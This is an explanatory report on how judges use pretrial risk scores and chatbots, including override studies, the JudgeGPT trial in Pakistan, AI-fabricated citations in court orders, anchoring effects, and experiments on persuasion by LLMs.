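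The differences between judges don't seem to be due to luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that judges who did badly in the first half tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after removing statistical noise.

However, some of the overrides may not have been deliberate. The study counts defendants as detained if they fail to pay their bail. A judge who set bail at $5,000, expecting the family to pay, could therefore appear in the data to have overridden a recommendation to release if the family didn't pay.

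The judges also worked in unusual conditions. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders added little. The judges therefore had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the score, which is a judge's main advantage over it. In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner could question the lawyers and, by Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimate, imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the grid would have. So we can't assume that nine in ten judges everywhere do worse than their tools.

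### What the better judges notice

Angelova and colleagues next divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so it is larger than the 10% who beat the tool. On average, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the tool in the stronger group and 3.5 points higher in the weaker group.

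The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts that the tool uses. When Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from those facts, the two models performed almost identically. But the stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mainly from how they used information that the tool leaves out.

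The written reports contain some of this information. Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whom staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone else, even though these flags did predict misconduct.

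Weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than stronger judges did for defendants with the same score, and their results were especially poor when they did. To set bail well, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, and the city's report didn't include that information. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

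This complicates the claim that the stronger judges are better at predicting misconduct. If treatment or supervision helps people stay out of trouble, part of these judges' success comes from what they did for the defendants they released, rather than from choosing the right people to release.

Weaker judges may also overreact to other people's cases. Angelova and colleagues found that after judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released about 5 fewer defendants per hundred over the next four shifts. A different judge had usually released the person arrested, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. The drop was 10 per hundred for defendants who weren't white and less than 1 for white defendants.

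Release rates fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and didn't fall among the stronger ones. This gap could be due to chance, because the estimates for the two groups are imprecise, but the overall drop is much too large to be chance.

Twenty-eight of the 62 judges also answered a survey about how they decide whether to set money bail. The stronger judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to race. The survey is small, but its results match the court records, in which the stronger judges ordered treatment more often and set bail less often.

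It is hard to tell from judges' backgrounds which group they belong to. Experience, party, gender, race and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict performance. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that result only just reaches statistical significance, and Angelova and colleagues tested many characteristics, so it could be due to chance. Research on New York's judges gives the finding some support. According to Inquest, judges there who used to be police officers or prosecutors are more likely to detain people charged with violent felonies, where the law gives judges the most discretion. But that research measures how harsh judges are, and a harsh judge can still rank defendants well by risk.

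### Blame and elections

A judge who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to override recommendations to release, because the mistake of detaining someone who could safely have been released stays invisible. Kentucky's judges often overrode these recommendations. When the tool became mandatory, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool.

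Those figures fit a fear of blame, but they also fit a sincere belief that the defendants were dangerous. Elections provide a better test because they make a scandal more damaging to the judge without changing the defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections with judges who did not. According to the appendix, 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017, and the data cover 38,953 hearings.

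Just before the election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. The score was no more accurate in the weeks before the vote than in those after it, so a change in the judges' opinion of the tool probably doesn't explain the shift. Releasing a defendant labeled high risk is probably most dangerous to a judge's career just before an election.

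Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind doesn't lead judges to use the tool more effectively. Agreement rates can therefore mislead, since a court that measured success by how often judges follow the tool would have seen an improvement before the election.

This fits Albright's explanation for Kentucky, in which a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the same idea mathematically, with the recommendation as a default and a penalty for the decision-maker who departs from it.

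### What judges say about the scores

Court records show which recommendations judges reject but not what they were thinking. Interviews can reveal some of that thinking, although judges may not know how much a score affects them or may not want to admit it.

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges in two states to think aloud as they decided invented but realistic cases. All eight worked in districts that use the PSA. Most said they cared more about the charge and the defendant's history than about the scores. One judge said they rarely looked at the PSA in court and called it invalid for domestic violence cases. Another said people charged with sexual offenses would probably stay in jail whatever the tool recommended.

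But some of the same judges also described deferring to the tool. One followed its recommendation when the score was very low or very high, and looked more closely at cases in between. Another followed it, for the sake of consistency, when it was close to the judge's own view. A third had been told in training to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the tool, even though its developer says judges are free to depart from them. If other courts gave the same instruction, their agreement rates partly reflect judges doing as they were told, not just judges agreeing with the tool.

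Judges can also use scores to manage pressure from outside the courtroom. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and describes their use of the tools as strategic. A score can make a difficult decision look more legitimate to people who want different things from the court. But relying on a wrong score can damage the judge's standing. Judges therefore have a reason to use scores selectively, whether or not they think the tool predicts well.

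Judges sometimes depart from a risk score without having considered it. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) examines judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending in Pennsylvania, where most of the judges interviewed ignored it. Pruss attributes this more to local court routines and the way information reached judges than to a general distrust of algorithms. The resulting decisions would still appear in the court's statistics as overrides, even if the judge never read the score.

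### Overrides before the judge sees the case

Someone else may have already overridden the tool's recommendation before it reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) visited eight jurisdictions and interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, mainly supervisors and the officers who prepare risk reports. In Virginia, these officers can formally depart from the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written justification.

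They also have less visible ways of changing the result. Virginia's tool includes a question about whether the defendant has a job, which officers are trained to define as at least 20 hours of work a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the work was on the books, because he thought the question was really about how people structured their time. Another officer might answer differently for the same defendant and produce a different score.

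Some defendants get no score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes avoided arranging one by falsely reporting that the defendant had refused. A public defender told Riley that when a note described a defendant as uncooperative, courts held it against them.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers advised departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge there who jails a low-scoring defendant may be rejecting the algorithm but following the officer, which makes overrides harder to interpret.

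### Explanations that judges misread

If judges reject scores partly because they don't understand them, explaining the scores might help. Yacoby and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations, which show how a small change in the facts would change the tool's recommendation. For example, an explanation might show that the tool would have recommended fewer check-ins if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two. The researchers hoped judges would see how much depended on a single fact and ask whether it deserved so much weight.

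The judges decided each case with the ordinary PSA report, then saw the explanation and could change their decision. At first, they mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. Others were confused because the screen showed both changes that would make the recommendation stricter and changes that would make it more lenient, which couldn't all be true of the same person.

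This misunderstanding could lead a judge in a real court to jail someone because of a conviction that the software had made up as an illustration. Poor instructions were not the only cause. After the first four judges, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of the next four could explain the idea correctly beforehand, but they still had trouble with the cases.

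Once the judges understood the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. They said their job was to decide about the actual defendant, and nothing about that person had changed. Only one judge said a large jump in the recommendation after a small change might be a reason to question the tool.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training partly explains this. Lawyers often reason about hypotheticals involving the defendant's conduct, such as whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had been more careful. But the explanations in the experiment were about how the software worked, which the judges didn't see as part of their decision.

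Eight judges are too few to show how often judges misread the explanations, and each had only about an hour. Still, they averaged 16 years on the bench, and all had used the PSA before. If they misread the explanations with researchers there to help, judges in a five-minute hearing are unlikely to do much better.

### Is prediction the judge's whole job?

So far, a good override has meant one that predicts misconduct better than the tool does. Many defense lawyers would object that a judge owes the defendant more than an accurate prediction. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, stresses that a score describes a group and can't show what any one member will do. Of the people whom the PSA flagged for violence, between 89% and 91% were not arrested for a violent crime within six months of release. A judge who jailed everyone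 flagged would jail about nine people who wouldn't have been arrested for a violent crime for every one who would.

The point about groups doesn't by itself favor judges over tools. A judge who thinks a defendant looks dangerous is also generalizing from other people, usually fewer of them and with less careful records. The objection is stronger as a claim about the purpose of the hearing. A defendant can explain that he missed court because he was in the hospital, or that he would lose his job if he spent a week in jail, and we might think the judge should respond to those reasons even if doing so doesn't make the court more accurate on average.

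Defenders of the comparison reply that under some bail laws, the judge's only task is to make a prediction. New York's judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could consider facts about the case and the defendant only if they were relevant to the risk of misconduct. The hospital stay is clearly relevant under that rule, but the lost job is relevant only if it affects what the defendant will do.

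Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges' pursuit of goals other than accuracy could explain the results. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and nonwhite defendants who posed the same risk, which suggests that the weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education level or charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group.

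The legal reply is therefore convincing about whom to jail in a place with such a rule, but it doesn't settle how many people to jail. The city's judges had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and a risk score can't determine how many missed court dates justify keeping one more person in jail. A judge who released more people than the tool recommended may have been right to do so. Angelova and colleagues compare judges with the tool at the same release rate, so their results aren't evidence against that choice.

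The reply also doesn't apply to sentencing, where the law lets judges consider much more than risk. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail for this reason, and warn that forecasting reoffending better wouldn't show that a model can improve on judges' sentences, which also depend on factors such as deterrence, retribution and remorse. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants whose youth raised their scores. If they thought a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, their overrides could be justified even if the scores were accurate.

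## What do judges use chatbots for, and with what results?

Judges who use chatbots mostly ask about the law or get help with their writing, but some also ask how a case should be decided. In the first large trial, courts in Pakistan reportedly resolved more cases when more of their judges had a chatbot. There are good reasons to doubt the size of that gain, and the trial did not measure whether the chatbot changed any rulings.

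### What American federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of federal judges. The researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 answered. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

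The judges preferred tools made for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI features of Westlaw, a legal research database, while 29% had used ChatGPT. When asked what they used AI for, they gave these answers, among others:

| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, articles and other text not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
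| Editing orders, opinions and other text filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting text filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Only two judges said they used AI to make decisions. The table lists research as a separate use, but the two can overlap. A judge who asks whether a statute allows bail on a certain charge is doing research, and the answer may settle the case.

The answers also depend on what a judge counts as AI. Fifteen judges named an AI tool that they used at least occasionally, then said they didn't use AI in their work. Several others mentioned reading the AI summary above Google's search results.

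The bigger problem is that 390 judges didn't answer. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about 9 percentage points, but that accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, or less willing if they didn't want to reveal their use. If none of the 390 had used AI at work, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but it is only a reasonable guess that most federal judges have tried these tools.

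### Rules inside chambers

A federal judge has a small staff, usually including law clerks, who are often recent graduates and do much of the research and first drafting. A third of the judges in the survey permitted their staff to use AI, including some who encouraged it. Another 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy.

These labels describe judges' policies only loosely. One judge who "prohibited" AI let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, and one who "permitted and encouraged" it banned using it to generate the content of orders and opinions. A third judge allowed clerks to try Westlaw's AI assistant, then prohibited AI for case research and decisions because the whole team thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

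About 40% of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, compared with 30% who used it themselves. The figure for staff may well be too low, because some judges said they didn't know what their staff did. Advice can also come from outside the office. One judge used no AI tools, but the judge's spouse did and passed on the research findings.

Use has probably grown since the survey. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), federal judges are increasingly trying AI for drafting jury instructions, summarizing case histories and preparing questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March 2026 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up. A judge who does this can act on the answer before the lawyers have a chance to dispute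 it.

### Judges who published their questions

A few judges have publicly described their exchanges with chatbots. The best known is Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the court had to decide whether a landscaper's insurance covered a claim over an in-ground trampoline he had installed. In a separate opinion, Newsom described asking chatbots whether installing one counts as "landscaping" and suggested that judges might use LLMs to help find the ordinary meaning of words.

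Newsom tried again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier and the sentence depended partly on whether the cashier had been "physically restrained". This time he asked three chatbots the same question about the phrase, ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but he found that they had a common core.

Publishing the questions lets the parties and other judges see what the chatbot was asked and test whether different wording changes the answer. But we can learn very little from Newsom's opinions about how chatbots influence judges' decisions. The court decided *Snell* on another ground, and earlier rulings already settled *Deleon*, so neither result depended on a chatbot. His questions were also narrow, about the meaning of a phrase. Judges who ask a chatbot who should win have much less reason to publish the exchange.

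### Errors in signed orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes. In a securities case, Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion containing quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

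After Senator Charles Grassley asked about the errors, both judges explained them in letters that became public that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Staff relied too much on AI in these cases, but the judges issued the rulings. A ban didn't prevent the error in New Jersey, and a survey asking judges about their own use would have missed both incidents.

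Nobody knows how common such errors are. Invented quotations are easy to detect by looking them up, and the losing side has a strong reason to do so. But if an LLM cites a real case and slightly misstates its holding, the mistake looks like any other weak legal argument. The known incidents are therefore probably unrepresentative of the errors that occur.

Recent AI errors by courts have made other judges cautious. Several judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey mentioned these errors, and one gave them as the reason for not exploring AI further. Another said they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. A third described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI tool's memo were fake.

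### AI text from the lawyers

Judges who don't use chatbots may still read text written by them, because lawyers and people representing themselves use chatbots to write filings. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was deciding a dispute over evidence in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) when he read a brief that partly persuaded him. He looked up the cases it relied on and found that some did not exist. He wrote that he had come close to including the fake cases in an order.

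Trial judges in Georgia, as in many American courts, often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order for them to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the state's court of appeals found that the trial court had signed an order relying on two cases that didn't exist. The appeals court threw out the order, fined the lawyer $2,500, and noted that the filings looked like the work of generative AI. If the trial judge didn't check the citations, signing the order was close to rubber-stamping, and the judge may not have known that AI was involved.

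One judge, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, told Jaitley and colleagues that they doubted anyone in chambers would notice an invented case unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. Other judges worried that people without lawyers can now produce long filings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous. Some chambers have started using AI to check whether the cases in a brief are real.

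When chatbot text reaches a judge through a lawyer's brief, the judge cannot question the chatbot as they could in a conversation, and the text argues for one side. But judges expect briefs to be one-sided, and an opponent usually has reason to attack them. When a judge consults a chatbot in private, no one else sees the answer, so it may face less scrutiny than a brief.

### Systems for whole courts

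American judges mostly choose their own tools. Courts in China and Brazil have gone further and built systems for general use.

Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports figures from the main court of Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China. In 2024 the court built an LLM system that now covers 85 procedures in civil, criminal and administrative cases, from filing to hearings and document preparation. Judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the provincial average. The court says dozens of other cities will adopt the system.

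The rise is large, but the figures are the court's own and include no comparison with judges who worked without the system. More filings, simpler cases or longer working hours could also explain the rise. The number of cases handled also doesn't show whether the rulings were right.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States. (The Pakistani chatbot described below has the same name.) Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil and served on the group that worked on the country's rules for generative AI in the courts. Brazil has one of the world's highest litigation rates, digital court records, and a national council that sets court policy. Its courts are building their own generative AI for core judicial work. National rules forbid some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others.

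Ferrari and colleagues attribute slower adoption in the United States partly to its decentralized courts, earlier trouble with risk scores, and invented citations in court filings. They also quote IBM's claim that some AI systems have cut case processing time by more than half. IBM sells AI to courts, so its claim deserves at least as much caution as Shenzhen's figures.

### The Pakistani trial

Pakistan is the only country where researchers have randomly assigned a chatbot to judges on a large scale. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges, and tested it on 1,559 of them, about half of the trial judges in the country. Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million cases pending in 2024.

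JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. It also searches a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, in a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The judge types a question, and the system turns it into search terms.
2. A keyword search ranks passages from the library, each about 1,000 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of one.)
3. The system adds the ten best matches to the judge's question.
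4. The model writes an answer from this material and its own training, with footnotes that open the passages.

Hidden instructions also require the model to cite only cases the search supplied. This should make invented cases rarer, and it lets the judge check a citation with one click. But a keyword search can miss a precedent that uses different words, and the model can still misread a real case.

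The trial had three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT for judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The first group was so large because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to get both the tool and the training. Its judges started in three waves, in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025. The other two groups started with the last wave.

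Each course consisted of six video lectures, homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practiced using JudgeGPT for research, summarizing and drafting. The course also covered the risks of bias and made-up citations, with repeated reminders to check answers against the sources. The generic course covered legal search tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but didn't teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Because the control group also took a course, attending lectures can't by itself explain any difference between that group and the others.

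### Who kept using it

Judges with targeted training sent about 212 prompts each over the period studied, and those with generic training sent about 25. Part of the gap arises because most of the first group had accounts for longer, and their homework required using AI. But 40 weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average, and the others fewer than 50.

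Use later fell sharply, from 692 of 1,326 account holders logging in at least once in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Some judges may have moved to newer chatbots, which can't be seen in JudgeGPT's records. Any effect from 2024 may no longer hold, especially as some courts' use of risk scores also faded after the first months.

Many judges in the control group also used AI. Before the trial, only about a quarter of judges said they were familiar with LLMs. At the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and targeted training raised this by only 13 percentage points. Comparing the groups therefore shows what JudgeGPT and its course added for judges who could, and often did, use other chatbots. The effect of having a chatbot compared with having none could be larger.

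### Did courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes how many cases each district resolves, but not how many each judge resolves. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to the first wave, and checked whether districts with higher shares resolved more cases in 2024 than in earlier years. They estimate that the median district, where about 20% of judges were in the first wave, resolved 1,848 more cases a year (6.3% of the average district's total) than it would have with none.

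This result depends on 487 judges and how they were spread across 118 districts, which partly reflects where judges had volunteered. It doesn't come from comparing the three groups, because the records end in December 2024, before the generic-training and control groups had started their courses. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that districts with higher shares had been different beforehand, but the evidence is still weaker than a direct comparison of randomly assigned judges.

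Pakistan's courts also had an unusual year in 2024, resolving about 5 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023. A few hundred judges with a chatbot can't explain an increase that large, so the analysis has to separate a modest chatbot effect from larger changes with other causes.

The estimate also implies a surprisingly large effect on each judge. Mehmood and colleagues convert it into 38.5 extra resolved cases per judge per month, a gain of about a third, to calculate the tool's value for money. But from March to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first wave, judges sent only about 27 prompts per account per month, including homework. Each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case. Even if judges who joined in September account for part of the gain, that ratio is hard to believe for a tool that judges used mostly to ask about the law and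 polish their writing.

The data may also contain an error. In the summary statistics, the share of first-wave judges in each district averages 1.68 and reaches 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The mistake might be only in the table, but if the same values were used in the analysis, a few districts could account for the whole result. It looks more likely that they were used, because the reported standard error, 600 cases on an estimate of 9,239, is many times smaller than correct shares would be expected to produce when caseloads vary this much between districts.

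When Mehmood and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of first-wave judges instead of their share, the estimate was still positive but much less precise. With all the controls included, it was significant only at the lenient 10% level. JudgeGPT may well have helped judges get through more cases, but the 6.3% figure shouldn't be relied on until someone resolves these problems.

### Were the decisions any worse?

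A court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues checked whether appeals rose. Appeals average about 19 for every 1,000 resolved cases, and they estimate that a district at median exposure had about 0.2 fewer per 1,000, a change of less than 1%. This estimate uses the same questionable measure of exposure.

The number of appeals is also only a rough measure of how good the decisions are. Many people who lose unfairly can't afford to appeal, and a litigant may not realize that a chatbot misread the law. How often higher courts reverse the decisions would be a better measure, but that isn't known yet because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

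The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions the judges had written before and after the courses. They asked an LLM, GPT-5-mini, to compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge, without telling it which came first. It preferred the later one in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group.

Two Pakistani lawyers checked this method on 90 pairs of opinions without knowing who had written them or when. Leaving out ties, the LLM agreed with the lawyers 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

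This is encouraging but weak evidence that JudgeGPT improved opinions. The analysis covers only 259 judges, who submitted the opinions themselves as coursework and may have chosen their best ones. The difference is only borderline significant, and part of it comes from an unexplained drop in the LLM's ratings of the control group's opinions.

An LLM may also favor text that another LLM has polished. AI-detection software attributed 15% of the control group's writing to AI, and about 9 percentage points more of the writing by judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. A very strong bias of this kind would have shown up in the lawyers' ratings, but 90 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate one.

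An opinion can be clear and well organized and still reach the wrong result. Mehmood and colleagues compared how judges explained their decisions, and someone who reads only the opinion can't tell whether the judge believed the right witness. They also looked for biased language about women and religion and found no significant change, but the margins of error were wide.

### What the judges typed

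JudgeGPT's logs are the best record so far of what judges ask a chatbot when they aren't answering a survey. Mehmood and colleagues had an LLM sort the judges' prompts by what the judge wanted:

| What the judge wanted | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | Nearly 60% | Precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction |
| Help carrying out a decision the judge had made | About 20% | Simplifying a judgment for the people involved |
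| Substantive delegation | About 20% | Whether to grant bail to a man accused of smuggling |

In the few remaining prompts, judges either asked for feedback on their own work or wrote something too unclear to classify.

Some judges asked the chatbot directly how a case should be decided. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business. One brother said it had belonged to their late father, and the other said he had started it himself on their father's land. The judge then asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

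A fifth of the Pakistani trial judges' prompts were substantive delegation, whereas only 1.8% of American judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they use AI to make decisions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of prompts, the second is a share of judges, and delegation includes asking for a draft. The Pakistani judges also have heavier caseloads and less help than American judges. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys, because judges may describe as "research" what someone reading their prompts would call asking for the answer.

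Use also varied widely between judges. For the median user, delegation made up about an eighth of use, but at least one judge used JudgeGPT only for delegation. Judges with targeted training used it more for improving and summarizing text and less for general legal questions, which they had been taught were especially likely to produce made-up answers.

Some of the delegation may not have involved real cases. The targeted course required homework with JudgeGPT, and judges may have practiced on invented disputes. The classification could also be wrong in places, because the LLM had only the prompts from which to infer what the judge already knew or believed. A judge who has decided to grant bail and wants to test the decision might type the same question as one who doesn't know what to do.

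The logs also contain only the judges' requests, so they don't show whether a judge followed the answer, argued with it or ignored it. Nobody compared the answers with the rulings that followed, and a comparison would have shown only how often they agreed, not whether the answers influenced the rulings.

The trial couldn't measure JudgeGPT's average influence on rulings because the public records give only the number of cases each district resolved, not who won. With data on each judge's rulings, the researchers could have compared how often judges with and without JudgeGPT granted bail, much as the Dane County trial compared decisions made with and without the risk score. We therefore know that some judges asked a chatbot whether to grant bail, but not whether the answers changed who was released.

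## Does conversational advice persuade more than a number?

Conversational advice probably persuades more than a number, but no study has tested this by giving some judges a score and others a conversation. In the largest experiments on laypeople, a conversation with an LLM changed political opinions 41% to 52% more than a short message written by an LLM. Other experiments show that a bare number can sway trained lawyers, even when they know it is random.

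### How a number moves a sentence

Anchoring occurs when a number or draft that people see first pulls their later judgment towards it. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune that landed on either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People's estimates leaned towards the number they had seen.

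Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether random numbers influence criminal sentences in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the experiments in detail. In one, practicing judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated clearly that the demand was a random number, but participants who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences.

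In the study's best-known version, the participants were junior lawyers rather than judges, and they produced the demand themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Most of them (79%) said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it influenced their sentences. Across this series of studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their sentences.

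The researchers also found that participants could think of incriminating arguments more easily after seeing a high demand, which likely helps explain the effect. A number may therefore work partly by bringing reasons to mind, without the judge noticing that the number prompted them.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the anchoring effect was d = 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73), which means the average person who saw a high number gave a higher answer than about 72% of those who saw none. In studies without a control group, the effect was 0.91, probably because they compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one, so the difference included the effects of both numbers.

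The true effect may be smaller, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which occurs when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. They also found preliminary evidence that the size of the effect depends on legal expertise and on whether the number is relevant to the case. Expertise may therefore make some difference, contrary to what Englich's experiments suggest, but experienced judges are clearly still affected.

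### Is a risk score an anchor?

In these experiments, the number and the decision are in the same unit, so a demand for nine months can pull the sentence directly towards nine months. A PSA score of 5 is not an amount of bail or a length of jail time, so anchoring is a better model for a recommended sentence or bail amount than for the score.

Many of the experiments also required participants to say whether the demand was too high or too low before choosing a sentence. Courts don't ask judges to do this. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that the effect disappeared without this step in an earlier study. They left it out of their own experiment, in which 475 German law students read a manslaughter file with sentencing demands from both sides. Both demands still influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference. The results were most consistent with some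 students following the prosecution's demand and others the defense's.

A chatbot can also give a judge an anchor. If a judge asks what sentence would be suitable, the chatbot may suggest a number of months and give arguments for it, so the judge doesn't have to think of any.

### Reading an argument or discussing it

The best evidence that conversation adds to persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rate a policy statement on a political issue from 0 to 100, talk with one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for it, and then rate it again. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message that an LLM had written.

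Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 points more than reading the message did, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that reading the message shifted opinions by about 7 points and talking by about 10.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and usually contained far more argument than a 200-word message, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the back-and-forth from the effect of seeing more text. Giving the readers a message as long as the whole conversation would be more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that smaller recent studies had different results.

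For judges, a message also differs greatly from a score because it already contains reasons. The gap in persuasiveness could be larger between a score and a conversation than between a message and a conversation, but these experiments didn't compare conversations with scores.

A conversational AI could change a judge's mind in at least four ways: by supplying reasons, selecting facts, sounding confident and answering objections. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

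### Supplying reasons

A risk score gives the judge a conclusion without the argument for it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Building a Better Lawyer* that this may be one reason risk tools have achieved less in practice than their designers hoped. An LLM, by contrast, can give as many reasons as the judge has time to read.

LLMs seem to persuade mainly by giving reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values moved opinions by less than 8.3 points.

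*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared LLMs with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours each. The LLMs still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters.

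The LLMs' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers limited an LLM to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

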